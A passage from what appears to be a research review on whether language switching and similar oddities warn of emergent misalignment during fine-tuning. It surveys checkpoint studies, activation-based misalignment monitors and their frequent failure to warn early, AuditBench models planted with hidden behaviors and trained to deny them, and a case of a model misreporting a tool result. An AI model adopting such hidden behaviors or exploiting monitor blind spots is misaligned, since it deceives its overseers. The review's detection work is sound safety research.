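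## Checkpoint studies of which change comes first

Researchers tested most of the models described so far after training had finished, so those tests can't show whether language switching or damage began first. Finding out requires testing the same model repeatedly during training, at intervals short enough to separate the two changes.

A check can recognize a failure very well and still give no warning of it. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for replies that loop until they hit the token limit. A rule that flags any reply reaching the limit separates looping replies from healthy ones almost perfectly, but only after the failure is over. They therefore set each alarm's threshold in advance, so that it flags no more than about 5% of healthy replies, and compare the position of the first alarm with the token where the loop starts.

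Small classifiers that used the internal activity of two models, Apertus and Llama, typically raised the alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. On a third model, Mistral, they mostly raised it afterward. Six simple formulas that used only the text, its length or the model's confidence gave early warning little more often than alarms at random moments. All these alarms worked within a single reply, not across training steps. Still, the formulas' result isn't encouraging for a language check, which also uses only the text.

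### Hallucination before malice

The most direct claim of an early sign comes from *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9,986 medical examples or 7,444 math examples. Each dataset came in a normal, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version, which made six training runs. Every two steps, a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts), malice and coherence.

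On the bad medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2. Malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 the malice score had reached 30.88 in the mild run and 47.03 in the strong one. Park and colleagues call hallucination a "canary in the coal mine" and say it came 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice.

The reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints doesn't match the onsets. With a checkpoint every two steps, that lead would be 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets, at step 2 and steps 14 to 16, are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six to seven checkpoints. The peaks don't explain the figure either. Hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between 15 and 40, so the ranges start five checkpoints apart and end ten apart. Both the slides and the abstract give the lead without a calculation. Perhaps the figure is in steps and runs until malice was already high, since step 20 is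 18 steps after step 2. For now, 12 to 14 steps is the safer estimate.

On the bad math data, the hallucination score passed 60 while malice stayed below 0.75%. A developer who took hallucination as a sign of coming malice would have stopped these runs unnecessarily. Park and colleagues still report an onset for malice on math, at steps 160 to 186. An onset therefore means little unless the change must also reach some minimum size. The math models may still have been harmed. In the EMERGE benchmark, models tuned on bad math became more deceptive even though they gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions.

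Harmless fine-tuning could produce the same warning sign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, found that hallucination increased with any amount of fine-tuning, on benign or malicious data. To isolate the effect of insecure code, the researchers had to subtract the scores of a model tuned on secure code.

The order also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints of their insecure-code models for misalignment and truthfulness. In five runs, misalignment rose and truthfulness fell by the end of the 40 training steps. The table shows the last checkpoint before each change became statistically significant.

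| Run | Last checkpoint before misalignment | Last checkpoint before loss of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | Step 8 | Step 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | Step 36 | Step 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | Step 28 | Step 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | Step 12 | Step 36 |

Misalignment appeared before truthfulness declined in three of the five runs. Truthfulness here means avoiding common misconceptions, which isn't quite the same as not making up facts. The order may also partly reflect which test is more sensitive to small changes. Still, a developer who waited for the Qwen model to become untruthful would have noticed its misalignment about 24 steps late.

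### A monitor for seven traits

A model's internal activity might change before its answers do. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they instructed the original model either to show it or to do the opposite, and took the difference in average internal activity between the two cases as the trait's direction, d.

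Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed, for each trait,

movement = (h_now − h_start) · d

where h_start and h_now are the average hidden states before fine-tuning and at that checkpoint. A statistical model then used the seven movements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

To measure the actual rate of misaligned replies, they asked 72 questions once each and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They set the threshold at 6% because it lies between about 1.4%, which chance alone could produce in an undamaged model, and about 8%, where misalignment becomes noticeable. If all 72 replies are usable, a model crosses the threshold with its fifth misaligned reply, so chance variation in a single reply can move the measured onset by a checkpoint.

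The monitor detected dangerous checkpoints very well but rarely gave early warning. On three datasets not used to fit it, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

In the runs on risky financial advice, the average lead was 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen and zero for Mistral and Gemma. The average across all runs was only 0.4 steps, so the alarms in the other 12 runs, on subtly wrong professional advice, must have come about 2.5 steps late on average. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a low-overhead way to decide when to run behavioral tests, but say that it doesn't consistently give advance warning. Their checkpoints were ten steps apart, so they could have missed a lead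 of a few steps.

They also compared the seven traits with seven directions for style and tone, including verbosity, formality and humor. A monitor using the style directions missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, only somewhat fewer than the 43.9% missed using random directions. Using the alignment traits, it missed 1.8%. Language wasn't among the style directions, and the comparison used internal activity instead of written replies, but the result still counts against surface signs in general as warnings of misalignment.

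Another experiment trained models on matched dangerous and harmless answers about extreme sports. Harmless training moved the internal activity along the seven traits 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor could usually still distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven traits. A count of language switches is a single number, so it provides no such pattern.

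Nghiem and colleagues did not report surface anomalies, and their design would have reduced them. They chose learning rates that kept most replies coherent, and they excluded incoherent replies and replies in code from the misalignment rate. But the judge had to label those replies to exclude them, so the same records could be used to check whether format drift came before the danger threshold.

### Internal features that rise before misalignment

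Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal "toxic persona" feature that seems to give an earlier signal. The feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

They then trained models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. The feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

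"Early" here refers to the share of bad data, not to training time. Each proportion was a separate training run, and a model trained on 5% bad data may never become misaligned, however long training continues. The result shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioral test, but it doesn't show that the feature rises first within a run.

The feature could also detect damage that the test missed. After training on examples of cheating at programming tasks, GPT-4o still scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature had become more active and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

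It isn't clear how far such features generalize. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transferred between misaligned models, and they argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. If the closest questions are also the first to get harmful answers during fine-tuning, the measured onset will depend on which questions the researchers ask.

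Wang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of when a surface anomaly appears relative to misalignment. When they tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, incoherence and misalignment emerged together within 5 to 10 steps. Among checkpoints with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. A check for garbled replies would therefore have caught nearly all these cases, though apparently not before misalignment emerged.

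They doubt that this is true emergent misalignment. Harmless human data produced nearly as much of it as harmful data did, and the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Some garbled replies may only have sounded malicious. For example, a model tuned on ordinary Python functions advised a user to keep a neighbor off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the training answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The likely cause is training on text that differs from what the model would write itself, which might also make a model switch languages.

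In models tuned on synthetic data, incoherence mostly appeared late in training. Code models that had trained for too long began to answer many unrelated questions in code, and some models tuned on absurdly bad advice also became incoherent. For these code models, format drift looks more like a sign of overtraining than an early warning. But misalignment from insecure code can also come late, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether the drift or the misalignment came first.

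### Sudden transitions

Some researchers have reported that misalignment arrives abruptly. If so, developers could watch for the turning point in the weights without generating any replies. Rao and colleagues tested a measure of this kind, which Turner and colleagues had introduced in 2025. Let v be the weights in one of the LoRA matrices, written as a single list of numbers. At step t, the measure is

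turn(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If the weights are moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Turner and colleagues had linked a sharp turn to the start of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not correspond to a change in the model's answers. The later phases had many peaks and dips, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the weight updates did not track the model's behavior any better.

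Response length largely explained the model's apparently rapid recovery, and it also affected whether the model could be misaligned again. After training on safe answers much longer than the risky ones, the model resisted a second round of risky training. When the researchers matched the lengths, that resistance disappeared. A checkpoint study of language switching would also need to match response lengths.

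A scoring cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a judge counts a reply as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, and the typical score falls steadily from 40 to 20 over 100 steps. The misalignment rate will jump around step 50, even though the model changed gradually.

The evidence that best supports surface changes coming first is a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked before alignment began to degrade, and changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior. An early warning sign would have to precede the damage in this way. But fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's style, so a style change would be a useful warning only if some feature of it distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones.

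### Stopping before misalignment appears

A developer may not need a warning sign if the model learns its task before it becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which each insecure-code model was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had by then learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

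Stopping training early worked much less well on reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned an average of 38.6% of the task, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. This is consistent with the early rise in malice that Park and colleagues saw on medical data. Misalignment probably appears early here because bad medical advice is close to what the misalignment test measures, so the model learns both together.

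These results suggest a simpler alternative to the language check: developers could stop training when the task score, which they usually track anyway, levels off. A language check would add most when misalignment appears before the model learns the task, as on the medical data. But any warning there may come only a few steps ahead, and stopping then would leave much of the skill unlearned.

Early stopping is a weaker alternative than the averages suggest, because Schreiber and Goldstein used the misalignment results to find the safe checkpoints. A rule fixed in advance would sometimes stop training too late. An early-stopped model may also have changed in ways that ordinary questions don't reveal. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted about as well as the version trained on secure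 code.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers less support for adjusting the training process. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both findings can be true because training loss can keep falling after the task score has leveled off. A developer who stops early may therefore end up with a higher training loss but nearly the same task score.

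### A checkpoint test for language switching

None of these studies appears to have tracked the language of the replies, so their results don't show whether language switching starts before misalignment, after it or at the same time.

Other easily measured signals have had mixed success as early warnings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports that the number of turns an AI agent took per task spiked about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. It suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count exceeds roughly 1.5 times its usual level. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) found warning signals less reliable when training networks to represent data without human labels. Even the best alarms, chosen in hindsight, went off within ten epochs (passes through the data) of the start of a decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also went off in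 some runs with no decline.

To test language switching, researchers could fine-tune several models on matched harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, as in the extreme sports experiment. All the training text should be in English, so that the data can't easily explain a switch to Chinese. Each run should be repeated with several random seeds. Because misalignment can begin within the first 20 steps, they should save a checkpoint every two steps at first and less often later.

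At each checkpoint, they would give the model two sets of prompts:

- Everyday questions in several languages, each written in one language and with no instruction about the language of the reply. A program counts wrong-language lines and stray characters, relative to the length of the reply.
- A fixed set of misalignment questions, some close to the training topic and some far from it. The researchers translate any wrong-language replies before judging them, and count incoherent replies separately instead of discarding them.

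Researchers should set the threshold for the language-switching alarm using harmless runs reserved for that purpose, then leave it unchanged for the main test. The limit on false alarms should apply to a whole run, because a run with 50 checkpoints has 50 chances to trigger one.

The choice of thresholds could make language switching seem to start before misalignment even if both start together. Suppose both start at zero and rise by 0.1 percentage points per step. If the language alarm goes off at 1% and the danger threshold is 6%, the alarm will come at step 10 and the danger at step 60, a 50-step lead that comes entirely from the thresholds. A developer could still benefit from that lead, because the language of thousands of replies is easy to check. But to learn which change starts first, the researchers would have to compare both rates with those in the matched harmless runs, using equal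 numbers of replies and looking for increases of the same size.

They should also compare the alarm with one that goes off at a random step, as De Negri and colleagues do for tokens. In one DeepSeek run, misalignment appeared only after step 36 of 40, so a random alarm would have come before it about 90% of the time. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, malice began so soon that a random alarm would have come before it only about 3% of the time. Ten early alarms out of ten would therefore be much stronger evidence in the medical runs than in runs like the DeepSeek one. The language check should have to beat the task-score rule and a few misalignment questions asked at the same checkpoints, too.

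Some of this may be possible without new training. If Nghiem and colleagues kept the replies from their extreme sports experiment, there should be 72 per checkpoint from each of 12 dangerous and 12 harmless runs, or 864 per group at every tenth step when pooled. A language classifier could then check whether switching increased in the dangerous runs before they crossed 6%, and whether the harmless runs showed the same increase.

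## Incidents of odd output traced to their cause

In the checkpoint studies, researchers knew which training was harmful and looked for a sign of it. In real incidents, someone notices odd output first, then traces it to its cause and sometimes checks what else has changed.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the Russian reply

Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example from Anthropic's system card for the model, a person in distress wrote in English that they were awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied in Russian. Someone in that state may badly need an answer they can read, so the switch was a serious failure in itself.

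To find the reason, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's hidden state in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. One copy of the model turns a hidden state h into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into a hidden state h′. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − h′‖²

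which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A vague text makes h hard to reconstruct, so training favors informative ones. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

The descriptions can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows one that refers to a phrase about a white jacket when the text contained no such phrase. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur over several tokens and checks them by other methods.

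In the distressed message, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared. At "sitting", the tool described "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next", which is confirmation from a different method.

A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "next" can't depend on "vodka", which comes later. The reply still could, because the model processes the whole message before answering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. At least for this prompt, this rules out the simplest explanation, that a stereotypically Russian drink triggered the switch.

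The researchers then examined five transcripts, including this one, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They searched the description at each token for mentions of languages. In every transcript, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This looks different from the switches that Deng and colleagues studied, in which a Chinese feature rose over the tokens just before the first Chinese word. Opus 4.6 seems to have selected a language while processing the prompt, which suggests a learned guess about the user more than a slip between two closely matched tokens. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so we can't tell how often the model made such a guess and still answered in English.

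### The faulty training pairs

The early guesses led the researchers to suspect a mistake in the supervised fine-tuning data. For example, if someone translates a Russian prompt into English but not the reply, the training example pairs an English prompt with a Russian answer. A model can predict that answer better if it notices small signs that the English is a translation and works out the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that matched this description.

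The model had therefore learned from the faulty examples to reply in the wrong language. As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch between prompts and replies is enough to explain this, without any wider disturbance. Comparing the language of each prompt with that of its reply before training could have exposed the faulty pairs, although it would also have flagged legitimate examples, such as translation requests.

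The evidence for this cause is good but incomplete. Anthropic's summary states that the data caused the switching, but neither the summary nor the longer paper describes a model retrained without the faulty pairs. That test would show whether the pairs account for all the switches or only some.

Anthropic also did not report how often the switching happened. Knowing the rate, and which prompts caused the switching, would help developers judge how many replies a check needs. If the model reacted to signs of translated English, a check using only polished English prompts might have missed the problem.

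Anthropic did not report whether the versions that switched languages were worse in other ways, which is the most important gap in the evidence for the warning-sign claim. An early version also sometimes brought up instructions from a fictional company in one of Anthropic's published safety experiments, although it didn't follow them. Nothing links this to the language switching. Anthropic tested several versions during training for dangerous capabilities, so it may have some of the data needed to compare them. It would be useful to run the same tests for deception and other harmful behavior on versions that switched often and versions that rarely did.

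Anthropic did consider wider damage for another oddity in Opus 4.6. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which at first suggested that the model might be lying. Further analysis showed that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The deception features became active only after it gave the altered answer.

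Anthropic found no evidence that this habit had led to other forms of deception, but noted that in theory it could, through something like emergent misalignment. The language switching raises the same question of whether it has led, or could lead, to broader problems.

The case also differs from narrow fine-tuning because Opus 4.6 was trained on many tasks, and the faulty pairs were one part of that training. A narrow dataset with the same mistake might cause more switching, because it would contain fewer correct examples to offset the bad ones. But the switching would still be evidence of the mistake, and not necessarily of any other problem.

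### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented verbal tic in a commercial model. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

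Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From those figures, mentions of "goblin" were about 78 times as frequent per reply with Nerdy as without it.

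The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had added to it. Among replies the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the team compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to replies with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 Nerdy replies to 3 in 100, they might also triple from 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies to 3 in 10,000. German spread in a similar way in the Pangolin experiment.

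Reusing the model's replies as training data could then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the playful replies mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it writes during training.
3. Developers use some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next round of training makes goblins more probable again.

OpenAI found many examples containing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

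OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. This removed the instructions that had produced most of the mentions, but it couldn't undo what the models had already learned. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. In the meantime, it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words.

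### What the word count added

Users had complained about the overfamiliar behavior before OpenAI counted uses of "goblin", so the count did not give early warning. It was more useful for tracing a change, because overfamiliarity is hard to measure, but a program can count "goblin" in millions of replies and break the results down by personality, reward and stage of training.

OpenAI knew about the rise in November but linked it to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 had launched, when it was too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. Breaking down the November figures by personality might have exposed the faulty reward months sooner. Even an early warning sign can be of little use if it looks too harmless to investigate.

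OpenAI did not show that the same reward caused the overfamiliar replies. That is plausible, since a playful personality and a chatty tone go together, but the two problems could have had separate causes. OpenAI also did not report any link between goblins and dishonesty, lost refusals or other serious misbehavior.

Developers can count replies in the wrong language without knowing in advance which language will appear, which gives this check an advantage over counting tics. Nobody would have put "goblin" on a list of words to monitor before the problem appeared, and OpenAI included it only because someone had happened to notice a few uses.

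### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language mixing can also accompany a large improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

The reward covered only whether the answer was correct and whether the reply had the required layout. For each question, the model wrote 16 replies, and the training signal for a reply with reward r was

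A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a correct solution in English and one that switches to Chinese halfway through both have the right layout, they get the same reward r and therefore the same advantage A, so training reinforces them equally. The language-drift theorems allow for this kind of change. DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in many languages, especially English and Chinese.

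Meanwhile, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A developer who treated language mixing as a sign of lost capability might have stopped a very successful training run. R1-Zero was still weak at writing and general questions, but DeepSeek attributes that to its narrow training on reasoning tasks and does not suggest that the weakness was linked to language mixing.

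To make the successor model, R1, easier to read, DeepSeek began with several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A 1,000-word chain of reasoning with 50 words of Chinese would receive a reward of 0.95 if the target language was English. Training with this reward slightly lowered performance. The mixing may therefore have helped a little with solving problems, although any extra demand on a model can reduce its accuracy.

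Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model didn't start mixing languages under a reward similar to R1-Zero's. Perhaps this is because supervised fine-tuning, which R1-Zero skipped, had already trained it to respond in Greek.

R1-Zero's language mixing showed that something was missing from the reward, but whether to call it a fault is a matter of judgment. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained to see which strategies the model would find. DeepSeek treated the mixing as a readability problem and reported no link to harmful behavior.

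### Invented user messages in AuditBench

The strongest evidence about cause comes from a research project, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used LoRA to create 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for testing tools that look for hidden behaviors. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to these behaviors, half with SFT and half with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from separate sets of good and bad replies.

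An AI judge scanned 11,060 test transcripts for behaviors that nobody had planted. It found that some models kept going after the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 2,240 transcripts (about 20%), all but five of which came from models trained with KTO.

The cause was a bug in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the reply that the model was supposed to imitate. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives. The test used 4,000 replies to 20 prompts, 10 of which came from conversations in which the problem had occurred.

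These models also provide a rough test of whether inventing user messages signaled the planted behaviors, and it did not. The SFT models, which made up half the set, had planted behaviors too but almost never invented user messages, so a check for invented messages would have missed nearly all of them. After the researchers fixed the data bug that caused the invented messages, the KTO models stopped producing them but kept their planted behaviors, which came from other training data.

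Milder problems also remained after the fix, and a developer who counted only invented messages would have missed them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the retrained models and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. But the models sometimes made up facts, such as their number of parameters, or went off topic, and one used a sexual term in an unrelated answer. The researchers regard these as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning.

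The scan also raised false alarms. The judge flagged several other strange behaviors, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further attempts. Repeating a suspicious prompt many times is therefore a sensible step before searching the training data for a cause.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

Odd output sometimes has a cause other than training. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to produce long, nonsensical replies. Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users*, reported that it was also mixing English and Spanish without being asked. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to a software update. The low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on some graphics processors, so the model chose the wrong tokens.

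Anthropic had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three bugs made Claude's replies worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which put Thai or Chinese characters in some replies to English prompts. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days and Claude Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

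Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model can write one stray Chinese character and still get the right answer, so a benchmark that scores only the answer will miss the problem. Counting unexpected characters in live replies might have caught it sooner. This is a good use for a language check, but the fault was in the servers and didn't come from fine-tuning.

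A developer who sees language switching after a fine-tune should run the same weights on different hardware or with different software. If the switching disappears, the training probably didn't cause it. The developer should also run the original model in the same setup as the tuned one, since a fault in the setup could affect both.

Many software faults produce no odd text. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 errors in software for running language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked normal but scored lower on standard tests. The true share is probably higher, because people notice gibberish more easily than a small drop in accuracy.

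### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The four training incidents differ in how people noticed them, but in none did the anomaly reveal serious harmful behavior that nobody knew about.

| Incident | How people noticed it | Did it expose a training fault? | Did it expose harmful behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 | Testing before release | Yes, mismatched prompts and replies | None reported |
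| Goblins in OpenAI's models | A search for tics after user complaints | Yes, a reward that favored creature words | No, users had already noticed the overfamiliarity |
| Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reading its reasoning | Partly, a reward that left out language | None reported |
| Invented user messages in AuditBench | An automatic scan of transcripts | Yes, user messages in place of replies | No, the planted behaviors were separate |

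Surface oddities may be better at exposing training faults because they often resemble their causes. Invented user messages came from user messages in the training data, and mentions of goblins came from a reward that favored them. A tendency to deceive might not leave a similar trace in the wording of ordinary replies.

However, selective reporting could account for much of this pattern. Companies are more likely to describe anomalies they have explained, so unexplained ones may be missing from the public record. That would make anomalies seem traceable to a specific fault more often than they are.

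Published reports could also leave out harmful cases. Suppose a company runs 100 fine-tunes, and 10 cause serious damage. If language switching appears in 8 of the 10 damaged models and 9 of the 90 undamaged ones, it is a useful sign, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If it appears in 1 damaged model and 9 undamaged ones, both rates are 10% and the sign is worthless. If the company publishes only three or four amusing cases from the undamaged group, outsiders can't tell which situation is the real one.

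The bias can also favor alarming stories. A company might well publish a case in which language switching led to the discovery of a deceptive model, because it would be striking. Anthropic's system card includes some unflattering findings, such as the misreported tool result, so the lack of any reported link in the Opus 4.6 case is slight evidence against one. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had described looking for a link.

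This problem affects AuditBench least because the researchers scanned transcripts from the whole project and also reported the oddities they couldn't reproduce. Companies could similarly record every case of language switching when it first appears, before anyone knows the cause, and later publish the full list with the results of their safety tests.

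## Running a language-switching check after a fine-tune

A record of language switches is useful only if developers count them the same way after every fine-tune. No standard check appears to exist, but past experiments suggest how to build one and where it is likely to fail.

### The procedure

1. Write a fixed set of prompts before training. They should be everyday questions in several languages, each in one language and unrelated to the training task. They shouldn't ask for code, translations or anything harmful, since the replies could then contain another language for ordinary reasons.
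2. Collect replies from the original model, the fine-tuned model and a control, which is a copy of the original fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data. Use the same temperature, length limit and software for all three.
3. Run a format parser. This program counts replies that are valid JSON, consist mostly of code or capitals, or stop at the length limit. It then removes code, links and quotations from the text.
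4. Run a language identifier on the remaining text, and count characters from unexpected scripts separately.
5. Compare the fine-tuned model's rates with those of the other two models.

The prompts should cover several languages because a change may show up in only one. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the token scores of fine-tuned models with those of the originals on ordinary text. One model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, including that they favor Spanish replies that mention a color. Color words appeared in the results when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

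The fine-tuned model needs to be compared with the original because some released models already switch languages. In a translation test by Zhang and colleagues, stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of replies from GPT-5-Chat, 2.27% from Qwen3-235B and none from Claude Sonnet 4. A fixed limit of 1% would flag the Qwen model even before the fine-tune.

The control is just as important. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful and harmless versions of four datasets, then asked it general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. Before fine-tuning, 1.08% of replies were incoherent and 0.08% were misaligned.

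| Training subject | Incoherent, harmless data | Incoherent, harmful data | Misaligned, harmless data | Misaligned, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.68% | 18.99% | 1.34% | 4.01% |
| Law | 5.54% | 22.67% | 0.33% | 25.29% |
| Medicine | 0.67% | 11.21% | 0.00% | 19.75% |
| Security | 9.58% | 19.38% | 0.12% | 26.25% |

Fine-tuning on harmless code made the model about ten times as incoherent as the original, so comparing it only with the original would have raised a false alarm. The harmful version of each dataset caused more incoherence than the harmless one, by 8 to 17 percentage points. This supports the warning-sign claim better than most surface measures have, although each figure comes from a single run and the incoherence score requires a judge model. A single threshold for all subjects would be unreliable, because the harmless code model (10.68%) was almost as incoherent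 as the harmful medical one (11.21%).

Outside an experiment, developers don't know whether their training data are harmful, so they have to make a control fine-tune for comparison. They can do this by training the original model on careful answers to the same prompts, written by a different model. The original model's own answers would be easier to use, but training on them would probably change the model very little, and almost any real fine-tune would then look abnormal beside the control.

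### Errors in identifying the language

A small program built to identify languages usually does it better than a chatbot. *CommonLID* (2026) compares the language identifier GlotLID with four GPT models on 15,000 texts. It uses F1, a score that falls when a program misses texts in a language or wrongly assigns others to it. On 76 core languages, GlotLID scored 93.5 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 91.8. On African languages, GlotLID scored 90.6 and GPT-5 scored 66.6.

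A score of 93.5 still implies errors on several percent of texts, while a healthy model may switch in 1% of replies or fewer. Chat replies in major languages should be easier to identify than this test material, but some kinds of text remain difficult:

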